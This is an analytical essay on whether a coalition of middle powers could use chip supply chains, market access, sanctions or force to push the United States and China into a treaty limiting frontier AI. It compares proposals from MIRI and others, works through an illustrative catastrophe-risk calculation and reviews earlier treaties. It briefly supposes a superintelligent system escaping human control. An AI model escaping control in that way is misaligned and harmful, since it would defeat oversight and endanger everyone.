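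Article 3 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI leaves out most of what worries people about frontier AI. It excludes national defence, lets a party exempt activities that protect its national security, and exempts most research on unreleased systems. For private companies, a party can either apply the convention's rules directly or take "other appropriate measures".

By Downs and colleagues' definition, this is shallow cooperation, at least for the European Union, the only party that has ratified, because it declared that it would apply the convention to companies through its own AI Act, passed two years earlier. A shallow treaty can become stricter, as the ozone agreements did after 1985, but those agreements already included the states with the most to cut. The convention sets no limit on how capable an AI system may be, so even American ratification would not slow any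 training runs.

### Two plans for a coalition

People who want to prevent superintelligence have proposed much deeper treaties. One plan, published in 2025, is for middle powers to start without either superpower. It would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of world population. Members would then:

- control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members
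- restrict imports of AI services from non-members
- answer dangerous research with growing penalties, from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation
- claim a right of self-defence in extreme cases, on the ground that such research is as threatening as an armed attack

Members would agree in advance which research triggers which penalty, and would act together so that a superpower could not single one of them out. The hope is that, as the coalition grows, one superpower will join to gain an advantage over the other, which would then have to follow.

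The population condition is harder to meet than the economic one. The European Union and Britain together have about a fifth of world GDP but only about 6 per cent of the world's people. Adding Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia still leaves the coalition below a tenth of world population. To meet the condition, it would need India or several other very large developing countries.

The other plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. MIRI argues that a treaty can work without every state joining if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them, and access to cloud computing. Members would deny chips to outsiders, forbid their own researchers from helping those outsiders, and offer supervised computing to states that join.

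MIRI assumes that the United States and China will join its proposed treaty early. The draft, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), puts the two countries in charge of an executive council. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries a couple of years before somebody else did.

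MIRI's argument gives the middle-power plan little support, because it is about how the two strongest states could contain weaker ones, and the middle powers would be trying to do the reverse.

### Who controls the chips

The best argument that middle powers could press the United States and China is that frontier AI depends on a very narrow supply chain, much of which is outside those two countries. The table combines MIRI's account of the main suppliers with how each country depends on the two powers.

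| Stage | Main suppliers | Dependence on Washington | Dependence on Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) | An American company | Limited |
| Lithography, which prints the circuits | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of the most advanced machines | Light sources made in California; NATO protection | Sales of older machines; raw materials |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Arms and military support | China claims the island and could blockade it |
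| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | American troops in South Korea | Both Korean companies have large factories in China |

Taiwan and South Korea would have to risk their own security to use this leverage against the United States. Taiwan also could not formally join a treaty deposited with the United Nations, though it could follow the rules from outside, as it did with the ozone treaty. The Netherlands is in a stronger position, but if it stopped selling new chipmaking machines, TSMC could keep making chips with the ones it has. Refusing to service those machines would have a faster effect, but it would harm Taiwan first.

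The Netherlands has already used much of its leverage against China. It has never licensed the sale of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and in 2023 it joined the United States and Japan in restricting some older ones. China responded by investing in its own chip industry. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) puts Chinese models only about seven months behind American ones. The restrictions are not quite a fair test of a treaty, because nobody offered to lift them if China accepted limits on AI. But a coalition couldn't make that offer convincingly without the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

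### Montreal's conditions

The Montreal Protocol's trade rules drew in outsiders because members already accounted for most of the market. AI computing capacity, however, is concentrated in the two countries a coalition would be trying to press. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) gives the United States roughly 75 per cent of the world's capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union about 5 per cent. If those figures are right, a treaty joined by every country except the United States and China would cover about 10 per cent of that capacity.

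By the same figures, the absence of the United States would damage a treaty more than the absence of China. A treaty missing only China could cover about 85 per cent of capacity and most of the chip supply chain, while one that included China but not the United States could cover only about 25 per cent of capacity.

South Korea followed the ozone rules because it wanted to sell cars and refrigerators to members. Members of an AI coalition would also mostly be buyers, but they depend on what they buy. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, argues for a middle-power coalition but admits that most of its likely members rely deeply on American technology companies to build and run their critical infrastructure. A ban on American AI services would hurt those companies, but also the members' hospitals, banks and armies that use those services.

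The US government has shown that it can cut off foreign access to American AI models. In June 2026 it ordered the American developer Anthropic to end all foreign access to two of its models, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026). Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to the more advanced model to institutions in fifteen partner countries. The government later lifted the order.

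Payments helped win over China and India, which mainly had future growth to give up. The middle powers have nothing comparable to offer a government that thinks it is winning a race for lasting military and economic superiority. MIRI's proposed reward, access to the coalition's computers, would mean little to a country that already has most of the world's computers.

### The European market

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest existing market lever. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the Union, wherever the company is based, and requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can order a model off the market and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which would be €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion.

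Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr would extend this approach to a group that might include India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil. They propose that these countries admit AI companies to their combined market only if the companies test models before release and accept independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). This is far more realistic than an embargo because testing costs a developer much less than losing several hundred million customers, and a company that has tested a model for Europe has little reason to skip the test elsewhere.

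But companies can also withhold products from Europe, as Meta did with a new model in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems and has little power over a model that an American company keeps in-house. Rules for selling in Europe can therefore make commercial products safer, but they can't stop a government or company from building systems it doesn't plan to sell there.

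### Retaliation, and the replies to objections

Both powers have recently punished smaller countries for milder actions than an AI embargo. In June 2025 President Donald Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules hurt American companies. In September the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, European carmakers began to run short of parts, and the Dutch suspended the takeover order within two months.

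Critics of the middle-power plan expect Washington to use this method on the coalition, offering each member a separate deal until enough of them leave. The plan acknowledges this weakness and suggests heavy penalties for members that defect, but says the coalition would ultimately depend on how strongly its governments believed in the danger. A government that expected to lose its independence or its population would be harder to buy off than one that joined for trade or prestige.

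Another objection is that American or Chinese leaders may accept enormous economic losses to get superintelligence if they expect it within two to five years. The plan's proponents largely agree, and say this is why it goes beyond sanctions. They think economic pressure might slow the programmes long enough for middle powers to prepare a military deterrent.

The threat of force is the least convincing part of the plan. The United Nations Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training an AI system is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The United States and China also have nuclear weapons, and many of the proposed members rely on American forces for their defence, so it is hard to see how a Dutch or Canadian threat to bomb an American data centre could be credible.

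Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, put more weight on persuasion. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they argue that no government would refuse a ban if it understood that superintelligence would kill its own people too. If a government refused anyway, they would accept military force as a last resort, and they cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. In that case a superpower attacked a much weaker state, so it doesn't show that a coalition of weaker states could coerce the United States or China. Their point about persuasion is stronger, but a government convinced of the danger would not need pressure from a coalition.

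Even a coalition that could apply pressure would need to know whether the pressure was working. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether states would accept the monitoring that a ban requires. It adds that in the long run, better algorithms are likely to let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make control of chip factories much less important.

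Middle powers might also prefer to use their leverage for something else. Winter-Levy and his colleagues advise them to find supply-chain positions that make the United States reluctant to cut them off. Forethought, a British research group, suggests they use America's need for their help against China to bargain with Washington. A government can't easily promise the United States a reliable supply of chip equipment in return for access to American models while also threatening to stop that supply unless the United States gives up the AI race.

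### One developer may be enough

The harm from landmines grows roughly in proportion to the number laid. If ten armies each lay 10,000 mines a year and eight of them stop, the world has 80,000 fewer new mines a year, even if the other two continue. A landmine treaty among willing states therefore does some good even if it influences no other state.

A catastrophe from superintelligence would not add up in this way, because a single system that escaped control could harm everyone. MIRI concedes that one reckless project outside a treaty could cancel the sacrifices of every member. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that two leading developers outside a treaty each have a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that eight weaker developers inside it each have a 0.1 per cent chance. If the ten risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

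1 − (1 − 0.15)² × (1 − 0.001)⁸ = 28.3 per cent

| Case | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All ten continue | 28.3% |
| The eight members stop | 27.8% |
| One leader stops and the other nine continue | 15.7% |
| The eight stop, and their pressure lowers each leader's risk to 14% | 26.0% |
| The eight stop, and their researchers move to the leaders, raising each one's risk to 15.5% | 28.6% |

The members' own restraint reduces total risk by only half a percentage point, while lowering each leader's risk by one point reduces it about three times as much. In the last case, researchers move elsewhere, and this leakage leaves the world slightly worse off than it would be without the treaty. MIRI also worries about such moves, since few people can advance frontier AI and even a handful could speed up another country's programme.

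The real risks are unknown, and the two leaders' risks may not be independent, since both could make the same mistake. But the conclusion holds whenever nearly all the danger comes from developers outside the treaty. It does not hold for harms such as fraud, abusive images and dangerous advice from chatbots, which hurt people one at a time. A country that regulates its own market protects its own people from these harms, much as it does by clearing its own minefields.

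### How quickly earlier treaties reached outsiders

The earlier treaties usually took years to change what outsiders did, when they changed it at all.

| Treaty | Change by an outsider | Time after adoption | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | China joined | 3 years 9 months | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol | India joined | 4 years 9 months | Yes |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | United States set a deadline for giving up most of its stock | 3 weeks | No, dropped in 2017 before it took effect |
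| Convention on Cluster Munitions | United States removed stocks from Norway and Britain | About 2½ years | No known return |
| Mine Ban Treaty | United States accepted most of the ban outside Korea | About 17 years | No, reversed in 2020 and again in 2025 |
| Kyoto Protocol | China widened its carbon market as Europe's border charge approached | About 27 years | Too early to tell |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | No nuclear-armed state has cut its arsenal because of it | More than 9 years so far | |

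AI develops much faster than this. Finke reports that one developer finished a frontier data centre in about four months. He therefore recommends that a treaty let members leave on four months' notice, so they could respond if an outsider began to catch up. The treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons both require longer notice.

China joined the Montreal Protocol about two and a half years after it took effect. If the computing needed for a given AI result halves every eight months, which is one central estimate, it would fall to about a thirteenth in that time. A treaty that banned training above 10²⁴ operations would by then allow a system that would have needed about 13 times that limit when the treaty began. Its members would have to keep lowering the limit to keep the same systems banned.

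Drafting also takes time. The Council of Europe convention took two years to negotiate and was still four ratifications short more than two years after its adoption. An AI accident could speed up diplomacy, and there are already signs of this. On 21 September 2026, about two months after the break-in at Hugging Face became public, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Twenty-two leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), but the leaders of the United States and China did not.

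The leaders issued their statement quickly partly because they asked for so little. The statement is not binding, and Enikos.gr's *AI*, a Greek report on the initiative, notes that it does not call for slowing or pausing development. The leaders asked for mandatory testing, shared reports of serious incidents, and a possible new international institution, which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would like to model on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

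### What members could prepare

A coalition that could not press the United States or China could still have a treaty ready for them. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan published that July that starts from a "verified slowdown" agreed by the two powers. If they ever wanted such a slowdown, they would need definitions, limits and inspection methods quickly.

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found that the thresholds suggested for regulation in AI treaty proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations, a 10,000-fold difference. They recommend a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit models above a threshold and could halt development if the risk was unacceptable. Coalition members could agree on a threshold and test the audits on their own developers.

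Coalition members could also define what counts as an AI incident. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other, but The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) points out that they have no shared definition of an incident. The two powers would find it easier to adopt a definition that thirty governments already used than one that either of them had written.

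Members of an AI treaty could practise verification in their own data centres, which would hold perhaps a tenth of the world's computing power. The nuclear ban's members have no warheads to practise on. Inspectors could train in the data centres, and engineers could test whether a chip can report what it is doing without revealing a company's secrets. Inspectors' mistakes would also do less harm there than in a tense inspection of an American or Chinese site.

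The members could write a treaty that the United States and China could join later, and bring it into force in two parts. The rules on audits, incident reports and inspections would need only a set number of ratifications, as the weapons bans did. The limits on training would wait until the parties held perhaps two thirds of the world's AI computing, so that no member would give up its own developers for a safety gain of half a percentage point. On today's figures, they could not reach that share without the United States, which would give Washington a veto over the limits like the one Russia had over the Kyoto Protocol. Inspections could still begin without American membership.

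Britain may have the best chance to start this work. It did not sign the September statement, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised leadership on a global agreement, and AI will be central to its G20 presidency in 2027, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). The United States and China are G20 members, so Britain could show them a draft before anyone asked them to sign it. They may be slow to consider it. When their presidents met with Russia's in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they agreed on nothing of significance, according to Gideon Rachman's *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026).
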